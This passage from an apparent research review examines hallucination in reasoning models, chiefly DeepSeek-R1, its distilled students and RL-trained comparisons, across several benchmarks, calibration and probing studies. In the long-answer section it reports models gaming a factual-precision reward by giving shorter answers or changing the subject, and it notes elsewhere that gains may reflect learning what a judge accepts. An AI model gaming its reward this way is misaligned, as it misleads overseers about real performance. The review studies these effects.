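They suggest that rewarding only the final answer is responsible, because such rewards ignore the steps in between. The sample can't test this, because it contains only questions on which R1 did worse than V3 and so leaves out any that the trace helped R1 get right. The first category also combines starting from an unsupported premise with drawing an invalid inference from a sound one, which Yu and colleagues recommend separating. All the errors come from R1, so they aren't direct evidence about distilled models.

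### Summaries that must keep to a document

A summary can be wrong in a different sense, by including something its source document does not. The best-known figures for this kind of error come from Vectara, which sells document-search software and a hallucination detector called HHEM. In its test, a model summarises an article and HHEM is used to check whether the article supports the summary.

In early 2025, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* reported hallucination rates of 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14.3% for R1. The rate was 3.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 16.1% for a preview version of QwQ-32B. The gaps were much smaller for OpenAI's models (1.5% for GPT-4o and 2.4% for o1) and Google's (1.3% for a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash without reasoning and 1.8% for one with it). Vectara, a vendor, measured these rates with its own product and has since changed both the documents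 and the evaluation.

The company's follow-up makes the R1 figure look less alarming. Five people checked 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged one model and not the other. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's, but classed 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's as benign, meaning that the added detail was acceptable given common knowledge. That leaves 13 R1 summaries and 12 V3 summaries with hallucinations that were not benign.

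One article mentioned the television show *Weekly Idol* and its two hosts. R1's summary called it a South Korean show, which is true but not in the article. Another article described plants in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 wrote "cannabis". If hallucination means a false claim, most of these additions are not hallucinations. The sample isn't representative, because Vectara chose cases where the detector separated the two models, and the company acknowledges that this may have inflated the share of benign additions.

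Vectara's earlier post, *deepseek r1 hallucinates more than deepseek v3*, is consistent with this. The median detector scores were almost the same (0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3), but the standard deviation of R1's scores was about four times that of V3's. Vectara interprets this as R1 producing many more borderline summaries.

Vectara also tested whether the reasoning trace was the cause. It copied R1's trace for each article into V3's prompt and asked V3 to write the summary. V3's rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%, and just telling V3 to think step by step lowered it to 1.5%. Since R1's traces did not raise V3's rate, the extra material seems to enter when R1 writes the summary. This suggests a tendency R1 acquired in training, but the experiment can't identify which stage of training produced it.

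### Long answers

The answer to a short question can contain only one mistake, but a biography or a several-paragraph explanation can contain dozens. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested R1 and QwQ-32B on six sets of prompts that call for long answers. On average, R1's hallucination rate was 10 points higher than DeepSeek-V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B's.

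In the standard method for such tests, which Chen and colleagues use, a language model splits each answer into separate claims. A web search then collects evidence on each claim, and a model decides whether the evidence supports it. If $F$ of $T$ claims are supported, the factual precision is $F/T$ and the hallucination rate is $1 - F/T$. A claim can fail because it is false or because the search found nothing, and Yu and colleagues point out that the second reason does not show that the claim is false.

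Precision also depends on how much detail a model gives. Suppose one answer contains 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and another contains 50, 40 of them supported. The second has twice the hallucination rate (20% against 10%) but more than four times as many supported claims. Yu and colleagues give this as a reason not to compare rates between long and short answers, and note that the models in this comparison may have given different amounts of detail.

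Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used precision as a training reward. Their model learned to write shorter and less detailed answers, since one safe fact earns full marks. When they rewarded detail as well, a model could still score by changing the subject. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward for a properly formatted answer has three parts:

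$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's}].$$

In the example above, the short answer has a first term of 0.82 and a $\log(1+F)$ of 2.30, and the long answer has 0.78 and 3.71. The weight $\lambda$ therefore determines how much extra detail can make up for extra errors. The last term penalises answers that stray from the question.

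They first fine-tuned a model on its own most accurate answers and then applied reinforcement learning with this reward. The hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 points, and the answers contained 23% more supported facts. The final test used a separate implementation of the same kind of checker as the reward, so some of the gain could come from learning what the checker accepts. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning necessarily makes a model less factual. Chen and colleagues suspect that R1 and QwQ-32B became less factual because their rewards mostly covered maths and code.

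### Small students answering from a passage

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, gave small reasoning models questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and scored the responses for faithfulness and accuracy. A response is faithful if a judge model rates it as supported by the passage, even if it answers the question incorrectly. Accuracy measures how closely the response's wording matches the reference answer.

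Across five question sets, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave faithful answers 66.2% of the time on average, 20 points below the 7-billion-parameter version. The rate was 81.3% for Qwen3-0.6B and 90.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. All of these are distillation-only models, so the comparison can't rank imitation against reinforcement learning, but it shows how much distilled models can differ. Qwen3-0.6B was more faithful than the R1 student with more than twice as many parameters, so a student's size isn't enough to predict its score.

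The traces were less faithful than the answers. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave faithful answers to 67.4% of a set of questions about news articles, but only 6% of its traces contained no unsupported sentence. This standard is strict, because a long trace fails if even one sentence is unsupported. When Nie and colleagues counted only the sentences that mattered most to the answer, the figure rose to 39.1%.

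Nie and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the 1.5-billion-parameter student, rewarding only the final answer. Average faithfulness rose from 66.2% to 77.3%, but average accuracy fell from 44.9 to 38.7. On the TriviaQA questions, this time with the passages supplied, faithfulness rose by 12 points and accuracy fell by almost 17. The training could therefore look like a success or a failure, depending on which score was reported. When they also rewarded each step of the trace for being faithful to the passage, average faithfulness rose to 79.8% and average accuracy to 62.3.

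### How R1 can improve and get worse at once

The tests reward different behaviour, and R1's results against V3 differ accordingly.

| Test | What counts against a model | R1 compared with V3 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Failing to give the reference answer | 4.7 points better |
| TriviaQA without documents | Failing to give the reference answer | 2.2 points better |
| TruthfulQA, HalluQA | An untruthful answer | 7.8 and 8.0 points worse |
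| HaluEval | Choosing the wrong one of two answers | 18.8 points worse |
| Vectara's summaries | Any detail missing from the article | 10.4 points worse |
| Six long-answer sets | Claims that a search doesn't support | 10 points worse on average |

R1 tends to supply related facts from memory. SimpleQA tests recall, so a correct fact scores a point there, but Vectara's test counts the same fact as an error. In a long answer, extra facts add to both the supported and the unsupported claims, so the share of unsupported claims rises if the additions are less reliable than the rest. These effects can occur even if R1 knows as much as V3.

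Abstaining less can also raise both a model's accuracy and its number of false answers. This may explain part of R1's gain over V3 on SimpleQA, where the published scores include only accuracy and don't show how often each model abstained.

OpenAI's finding that o3 hallucinated more than o1, cited by Yao and colleagues, also calls for caution. It compares two reasoning models, so it can't show what reasoning training did to either of them. The system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's report on their safety and reliability tests, includes PersonQA, a set of questions about people. PersonQA follows OpenAI's own protocol, so its rates can't be compared with SimpleQA's or Vectara's.

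### Later models

Few comparisons report correct answers, false answers and abstentions side by side. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) does so for several models asked about obscure facts. Its evaluators ran each model four times, except Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview, which they ran once.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 75.0% | 22.4% | 2.6% |
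| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 73.7% | 25.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, trace off | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, trace on | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 89.7% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 27.6% | 69.9% | 2.6% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 questions, so the small differences between the DeepSeek models mean little. The evaluators also found that their questions were easier than SimpleQA's.

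The gap between Phi-4-reasoning-plus and the others is far too large to be chance. This 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model was trained to imitate a stronger model's traces and then had a short round of reinforcement learning, so it is usually classified as a full-pipeline model. It still answered about 70% of the questions falsely and abstained on fewer than 3%. The evaluators did not test its starting model, so it is unclear whether its reasoning training helped or hurt. But adding reinforcement learning clearly didn't give it a large model's knowledge or train it to abstain when it lacked that knowledge.

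These figures don't describe the newest flagships, since even Gemini 3 Pro preview dates from late 2025. The early-2025 figures also can't be updated by adding newer models to the same list. Yu and colleagues conclude that the scores in developers' reports and on Vectara's successive leaderboards apply only to particular systems and dated test procedures, and "cannot form one continuous ranking".

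### What the tests do not explain

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (January 2026), treats the conflict between Yao and colleagues and Li and Ng as an open debate about whether full-pipeline models hallucinate more. For R1, differences between the tests explain much of the conflict. R1 recalls obscure facts better than V3 but keeps less strictly to a document, and both findings can be true. HaluEval is the least informative of the tests because many models did worse than chance on it.

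Li and Ng gave R1 and o1 the same questions and used the same judges, yet R1 did worse than V3 on every test and o1 did better than GPT-4o. In Vectara's test, o1's hallucination rate was 0.9 points above GPT-4o's, while R1's was 10.4 points above V3's. Each study used the same test for both models, so the difference must come from the models themselves. One plausible cause is the mix of tasks that their developers rewarded. Experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Nie and colleagues both show that changing the reward can change the result, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to check whether this explains the difference.

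The studies agree more about small distilled models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did worse than its comparison model on all five tests in the two studies, although Yao and colleagues compared it with its base model and Li and Ng compared it with a chat model. The loss is probably real, since it appeared across different tests, judges and baselines.

Among 32B models, neither Li and Ng's study nor Yao and colleagues' shows that reinforcement learning leaves a model more factual than imitation does. The closest match in size in Li and Ng's results is between QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. QwQ-32B hallucinated 3.5 points less on TruthfulQA, but 3.9 points more on HaluEval and 3.2 points more on HalluQA. Only the HaluEval difference, which favours the distilled model, is clearly larger than chance. On Yao and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also scored higher than DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained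 from the same starting model by reinforcement learning alone.

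## How distilled models go wrong inside the reasoning trace

Accuracy scores show that small distilled models answer fewer factual questions correctly, but not how they arrive at wrong answers. To investigate this, Yao and colleagues examined the reasoning traces. They collected wrong answers from one model of each training type and had Qwen3-32B, which had also graded their accuracy tests, check each response for two failures.

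In flaw repetition, the model keeps rewording one faulty line of thought without trying another, sometimes until it hits its length limit and gives no answer. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the conclusion the model reached in its trace.

| Model | Test | Flaw repetition | Think-answer mismatch | Neither (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (full pipeline) | SimpleQA | 5.6% | 1.0% | 93.4% |
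| GLM-4-Z1-32B (full pipeline) | TriviaQA | 5.8% | 1.0% | 93.2% |
| DeepMath-Zero (RL only) | SimpleQA | 17.8% | 4.6% | 77.6% |
| DeepMath-Zero (RL only) | TriviaQA | 14.7% | 4.3% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek student (distillation only) | SimpleQA | 9.7% | 1.0% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek student (distillation only) | TriviaQA | 17.9% | 1.7% | 80.4% |

The last column is calculated by subtracting the other two from 100%. It is a minimum because some responses may show both failures.

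On TriviaQA, the distilled model repeated itself in 17.9% of its wrong answers, about three times the full-pipeline model's rate. It gave a final answer that didn't match its reasoning only slightly more often than the full-pipeline model did, so repetition is the failure that sets it apart. But at least four in five of its wrong answers showed neither failure. In most of those, the model presumably recalled or guessed something false.

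Repetition and mismatch can't explain all of the RL-only model's loss of accuracy either. DeepMath-Zero scored 20.1 points below its starting model on TriviaQA. It missed 65.6% of the questions, and at most 19% of those misses, or about 12.5% of all questions, involved one of these failures. Even if the starting model had answered every question in that 12.5% correctly, more than a third of the loss would remain unexplained.

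It isn't clear which distilled model the table describes, because the table lists DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student but the text refers to the 32-billion one. If it was the smaller model, the comparison with GLM-4-Z1-32B is also between models of different sizes. If it was the larger one, repetition occurred on roughly 6.6% of all TriviaQA questions, yet the student scored only 1.1 points below its starting model. Most of the repetition would then have fallen on questions the starting model also missed, or gains on other questions would have offset it.

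### What repetition does and does not prove

Yao and colleagues describe flaw repetition as a failure to retrieve knowledge that the model has, but they did not test whether the model had it. A model that never learned a fact might also repeat flawed reasoning, and better retrieval would not help it.

Yu and colleagues add that repetition alone is not evidence that an early error caused the later ones, because the later claims have to depend on the earlier one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) report some evidence of dependence in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled a truthful and a hallucinated response to the same question from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. In the later steps of the hallucinated trace, the model's attention (the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one) went to earlier faulty steps,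 which made the errors hard to correct. Some of those faulty steps had revised reasoning that was originally right. This was a case study, so it suggests a mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

Yao and colleagues illustrate think-answer mismatch with a response from the 32-billion-parameter student. The model was asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band. In its trace, it settled on Freddie Keppard but wrote that it was not entirely confident. It then named Fred Hager in its answer, without expressing any doubt.

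The paper lists Keppard as the correct answer, but the pianist Jelly Roll Morton usually gets the credit. If Morton is right, the trace and the answer were both wrong, and the example doesn't show a student finding the truth and then losing it. It still shows a mismatch between the trace and the answer. The answer also omits a doubt that appears in the trace, so a user who reads only the answer would have no reason to check it.

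### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Yao and colleagues asked a model each TriviaQA question ten times. They treated the most common response as the model's answer and the share of responses that matched it as the model's confidence. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times therefore counts as fully confident, even if its wording expresses doubt.

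They summarised the results as expected calibration error. They don't print a formula, but the usual method sorts the questions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ questions fall in bin $b$, $\text{conf}(b)$ is the average confidence there and $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 40 of them all ten responses agree, and 28 of these answers are right. On the other 60, five of the ten responses agree, and 27 of these answers are right. The gaps are $|0.70 - 1.00| = 0.30$ and $|0.45 - 0.50| = 0.05$, so the expected calibration error is $0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.15$.

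The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If 33 of the 60 had been right, the model would have been slightly underconfident on them and the result would still be 0.15. A low value also doesn't mean the confidence is useful. A model that reports 55% confidence on every question and gets 55% of them right has an error of zero, but its confidence can't help a user tell its right answers from wrong ones.

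The table gives the published results next to each model's change in TriviaQA accuracy. For the last three models, the starting value is calculated from the published increase.

| Model | Training | ECE of starting model | ECE of reasoning model | Change in TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Full pipeline | 0.146 | 0.120 | +2.7 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 0.114 | 0.156 | −20.1 |
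| Qwen3-14B | Distillation only | 0.110 | 0.183 | +1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation only | 0.112 | 0.127 | −5.7 |

Yao and colleagues emphasise that calibration improved in the full-pipeline model, GLM-4-Z1-32B, and worsened in the other three. But GLM-4-Z1-32B had the worst calibrated starting model of the four, and it ended up only 0.007 ahead of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Calibration worsened most in Qwen3-14B, even though its TriviaQA accuracy rose. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a student whose calibration has worsened.

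The sampling settings may also have affected the results, because confidence here is agreement between samples. Yao and colleagues ran the Qwen2.5 models at a temperature of 0.7 and the DeepSeek students at 0.6, and a lower temperature makes samples agree more often. They also let the students choose from a wider pool of candidate tokens, which makes samples agree less often. These settings might explain the small increase of 0.015 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but they would less easily explain the increase of 0.073 for Qwen3-14B. None of these figures can show whether a student took its confidence from its teacher.

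### The hidden-state probe

A model's internal activations might still carry information about which questions it can answer even when its responses are badly calibrated. To test this, Yao and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict whether the model would answer a TriviaQA question correctly. Its input was the model's hidden state (the numbers the model computes internally at a given token) at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They tested the probe on a held-out 20% of the questions.

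They report that the probe's accuracy rose after full-pipeline training and fell after imitation alone or reinforcement learning alone. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it fell from 63.2% to 47.2%. They conclude that these two kinds of training remove some of the information about uncertainty from a model's hidden states.

However, 63.2% and 47.2% are also those two models' TriviaQA scores. Nine of the ten accuracies in the probe table match the same model's TriviaQA score to the decimal. The exception is the doubtful 53.9% for MiMo-7B-Base.

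A working probe is unlikely to produce this match. A probe that always predicted "correct" would be right about as often as the model, but there are only about 3,600 held-out questions, so its accuracy would typically differ from the model's score on the full set by several tenths of a point. The values are also implausibly low. The table gives 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, but a probe that always predicted "wrong" would have been right about 84.5% of the time. Someone may have copied the accuracy scores into the table by mistake. Until Yao and colleagues explain the match, the probe results can't support any conclusion about how distillation affects a model's hidden states.

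### How far the parameters moved

Researchers call the loss of earlier knowledge through fine-tuning catastrophic forgetting. Yao and colleagues considered whether larger parameter changes led to more hallucination. For a reasoning model with parameters $\theta_i$ and a starting model with parameters $\theta_{i,b}$, they calculated the mean absolute change,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\theta_i - \theta_{i,b}|.$$

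The measured change, in hundredths, was 0.0040 for DeepMath-Zero, 0.1590 for Qwen3-14B, 0.3374 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 1.1529 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. GLM-4-Z1-32B, the full-pipeline model, changed the most but hallucinated relatively little. Yao and colleagues therefore argue that factors other than the size of the change, such as training data and objectives, must also contribute to hallucination.

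In their conclusion, they interpret the same numbers differently. They write that imitation alone and reinforcement learning alone cause "a significant drop in the volume of parameter updating", and that this may explain the hallucination. This makes smaller changes a possible cause, although they earlier treat the size of the change as a poor explanation.

The data are inconclusive. DeepMath-Zero's parameters moved about 40 times less than Qwen3-14B's, yet it lost far more accuracy, which fits the conclusion. But R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's parameters moved twice as far as Qwen3-14B's and it also lost more accuracy, which is consistent with ordinary forgetting. The comparison covers only four models, each with a different starting point, and an average over billions of parameters doesn't show whether the ones that moved matter for recalling facts. The overall average for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is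 also odd, because it is higher than the averages for the model's attention layers (0.2793), its other main layers (0.1714) and its embeddings (0.0749). Either the few remaining parameters changed enormously or the overall average was calculated in some other way.

### The same model with and without a trace

Yao and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with and without its reasoning trace, which separates the effect of the trace from that of training.

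Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with the reasoning trace on and off. They used a corrected 1,000-question subset of SimpleQA and 1,000 simple questions about people and things from EntityQuestions. From up to 100 answers per question, they estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is right. Turning the trace on raised this probability for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on the SimpleQA subset at some values of $k$. Most of the questions need only one fact, so the benefit can't come mainly from breaking a problem into steps.

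Gekhman and colleagues ran further experiments on Gemini-2.5-Flash to find out where the benefit came from. In one, they replaced each trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Compared with no trace, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on the SimpleQA subset and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation that the additional tokens allow. On the SimpleQA subset, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

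In another experiment, the researchers extracted the facts that the model had recalled in its trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with the trace turned off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, given a list of the first nine kings of Nepal, it correctly named the tenth. Recalling related facts seems to make it easier for the model to recall the answer.

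Whether the facts in a reasoning trace help a model answer correctly depends on whether they are true. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check each fact in the traces, and kept only the traces where it reached a verdict on every fact. On the SimpleQA subset, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one wrong fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

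Hard questions could produce both wrong facts and wrong answers, so they also compared traces for the same question, and the gap shrank considerably but remained. When they plotted each question's success rate with wrong facts against its rate with correct ones, the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. Sampling noise may explain some of that shortfall, because it flattens a fitted line and some of the rates came from as few as ten traces.

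Yu and colleagues point out that Gekhman and colleagues observed wrong facts in the traces rather than inserting them. A trace that is already going badly may contain more wrong facts and also end in a wrong answer, without one causing the other. To show causation, an experimenter would have to insert the false step. Choosing only traces with correct facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the SimpleQA subset and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions, so even a perfect filter would have a modest effect.

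None of the three models is distillation-only, but the results are relevant to the distilled pairs. If writing a trace also helps a distilled student, the student's score already includes that help, and fine-tuning must have done more damage than the drop in accuracy shows. A small student may also get less help than its teacher, because it learns the teacher's habit of listing related facts but may not know those facts. Both points are inferences that could be tested by turning off the students' traces.

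How much a better trace could recover depends on whether the student still has the facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished between facts a model had stored but couldn't recall directly and facts it had not stored. In models trained to reason, writing a trace recovered 40–65% of the first group and only 5–15% of the second. The damage could be reversible if distillation mostly weakens a student's access to its knowledge, but longer or better traces won't recover much if it overwrites that knowledge.

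In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they can by default. They tested four such models on questions from TriviaQA and another dataset, with and without an instruction to think step by step, which these models don't need for maths or code. They also found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can teach a model to recall better. This partly supports Yao and colleagues' idea that imitation teaches a model the form of reasoning without teaching it to search its memory, but the weakness doesn't seem to be limited to distilled models.

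### More reasoning from the same model

Making a reasoning trace longer is different from turning reasoning on. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models, including three of DeepSeek's distilled models, on SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions. They prompted most models to answer only if sure, and counted correct answers, false answers and abstentions separately. To lengthen the reasoning of the distilled models and the Qwen3 models, they added "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning.

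Accuracy did not rise consistently for most models. The rate of false answers changed much more, mainly because the models became more or less willing to answer. At higher reasoning effort, the share of SimpleQA questions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered falsely rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new false answers were to questions on which it had abstained at low effort. In one trace, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, inventing supporting details along the way.

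Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. This shift is weaker evidence than it seems because the traces had grown more than eightfold. The wrong answer probably appeared later in absolute terms, and the model then kept returning to it for much longer.

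They also give a theoretical reason why more reasoning has limited value. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question $c$, $\hat p$ the trained model and $\hat R$ its final response. With no outside source, everything the model writes comes from its parameters, so

$$I(A; \hat R \mid c) \le I(A; \hat p \mid c),$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A trace can bring out information but can't add any. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, the probability of not giving the right one is at least

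$$1 - \frac{I(A; \hat p \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}.$$

For a birthday that the model never learned, $I = 0$ and $m = 365$, so the model fails at least 88% of the time however long it reasons. The bound is loose, since a random guess fails 99.7% of the time. Abstaining counts as failing here, so the theory doesn't predict the number of false answers, which also depends on how often the model answers.

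Longer reasoning doesn't always lead to more false answers, though. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about terms and entities that don't exist. Reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, but gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. At medium and high effort, it often reached the token limit before finishing, so some false answers may not have been counted. Jung and Gonen conclude that the amount of reasoning can't be the only reason reasoning models hallucinate more, so training may also contribute.

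DeepSeek's distilled students responded differently to longer reasoning than gpt-oss-20b did. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's rate of false answers on SimpleQA fell by more than 12 points as its average trace grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens. When a false answer disappeared, the model abstained 88.8% of the time and answered correctly 11.2% of the time. The Qwen-7B and Llama-8B students showed no consistent change. Even after improving, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave more false answers than R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained on the same DeepSeek dataset.

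## Experiments that apply imitation and reinforcement learning to the same starting model

The released models that Yao and colleagues compared differ in starting point, training data and developer as well as training method. Several groups have avoided this problem by training copies of one model in different ways, though on a far smaller scale than the training behind DeepSeek-R1 and its students.

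### Four ways to train a model on factual questions

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, started from Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all in versions that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. They trained copies of each model with four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers, as distillation does.
- In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes five answers to each question and then trains on one of its own correct ones. The cycle repeats up to 15 times.
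- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The better answer here was the reference answer, and the worse one was the model's most frequent mistake in 16 attempts.
- Reinforcement learning used the same group-based algorithm as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with five answers per question. The reward was 1 if a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted the answer and 0 otherwise.

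The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. Yang and colleagues kept training and test questions separate and removed any test question about the same fact as a training question, so a model could not raise its test score by memorising the training answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Starting model | Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Rejection fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
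|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 63.5 | 62.4 | 65.2 | 64.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 30.2 | 29.5 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PopQA | 23.5 | 29.5 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleQA | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | TriviaQA | 54.9 | 57.7 | 59.6 | 55.6 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Natural Questions | 22.8 | 25.4 | 25.3 | 23.1 | 36.9 |
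| OLMo-2-7B | PopQA | 21.1 | 25.7 | 25.9 | 21.3 | 27.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | SimpleQA | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 49.4 | 51.8 | 53.7 | 52.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 21.4 | 23.7 | 27.0 | 22.9 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | 17.0 | 22.1 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleQA | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

Outside SimpleQA, reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy in all nine rows, with an average gain of about 10 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised seven of the nine scores by 2 to 6 points. It lowered Llama's TriviaQA score by 1.2 points, less than two standard errors, and its Natural Questions score by 0.7 points. On PopQA, Qwen did about as well with supervised fine-tuning as with reinforcement learning.

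No method improved SimpleQA. After reinforcement learning, Llama answered about 15 fewer of the 2,192 test questions correctly, a difference of one standard error.

The judge may have inflated the gains a little. Yang and colleagues had people grade 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. The judge never accepted an answer that the people rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11 correct answers from before training and five from after. Correct answers therefore rose from 45 to 59 by the judge's count and from 56 to 64 by the human count. The samples are too small to justify correcting the table, but some of the improvement may come from models learning to phrase answers in a way the judge accepts.

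### Why reinforcement learning improved recall

Yang and colleagues think the training brought out facts that the models already had. To test this, they sampled 128 answers to each question from the untrained model and counted the correct ones. They then looked at the Natural Questions items that the untrained model got wrong when it gave its single most likely answer. The trained model correctly answered about 52% of the items with 9 to 16 correct samples, about 84% of those with 65 or more, and even 6–13% of those with none.

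They also measured how often at least one of $k$ sampled answers was right. The trained models needed only one or two samples to match what the untrained ones achieved with 16 or 32, but by 256 samples the gap had narrowed substantially. The training seems to have turned correct answers that the models had rarely given into their most likely ones. If it had taught many new facts, the trained models should have stayed well ahead.

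The most useful training questions were those the model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the data, and training on them alone gave 83% of the full improvement. Training on an equally large set of questions that the model answered correctly at least half the time gave only 31% of it, because a question has no effect when all five answers earn the same reward.

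A model can learn from questions it failed in all 128 attempts, because 128 attempts can miss a rare correct answer. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly on each attempt will fail 128 times in a row about 28% of the time. During training, it answers each question 40 times (five answers in each of eight passes), so it has a 33% chance of getting it right at least once even if its chance per attempt doesn't improve. Once it does, the reward makes that answer more likely in later passes.

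Reinforcement learning can't work if the model never produces the right answer, and Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on SimpleQA to how rarely the model was rewarded. SimpleQA also had only 2,000 training questions, compared with 10,000 for TriviaQA, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training on the other sets didn't noticeably improve performance on SimpleQA either.

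### How far this bears on distillation

The prompt told the models to answer with a single entity as concisely as possible, so none of them wrote a reasoning trace. The supervised models also weren't distilled from a reasoning model. Yang and colleagues describe the training data for DPO and rejection fine-tuning but not the answers the supervised models imitated. These were probably the reference answers, which also served as the preferred answers in DPO. Learning to give a short reference answer is very different from imitating thousands of tokens of a teacher's reasoning. It also trains a model to state facts it may not know, which some researchers suspect causes hallucination.

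The results also don't include how often the models declined to answer. If they never did, Llama's rate of false answers on TriviaQA fell from 36.5% to 30.1% after reinforcement learning. But the reward treated "I don't know" the same as a mistake, so the models may also have become more willing to guess. No model was trained with imitation and then reinforcement learning, so none corresponds to a full-pipeline model.

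Reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage recall. DeepMath-Zero, which was trained on maths problems with reinforcement learning alone, lost 20.1 points on TriviaQA, while Yang and colleagues' models gained 6 to 11 points on the same benchmark after similar training on factual questions. The starting models and prompts differed, but what developers reward probably matters more than whether they use reinforcement learning.

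### The argument against rewarding only the final answer

Li and Ng compared released models and found more hallucination after reasoning training. Their three-step theoretical explanation assumes a reward $R$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

1. Training estimates how to change the model from sampled answers. Each sample contributes $g = R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$. If the model is right with probability $p$, then $g$ is zero most of the time and large occasionally. Treating the correct answer $y^*$ as unique, its variance is

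$$p(1-p)\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \rVert^2.$$

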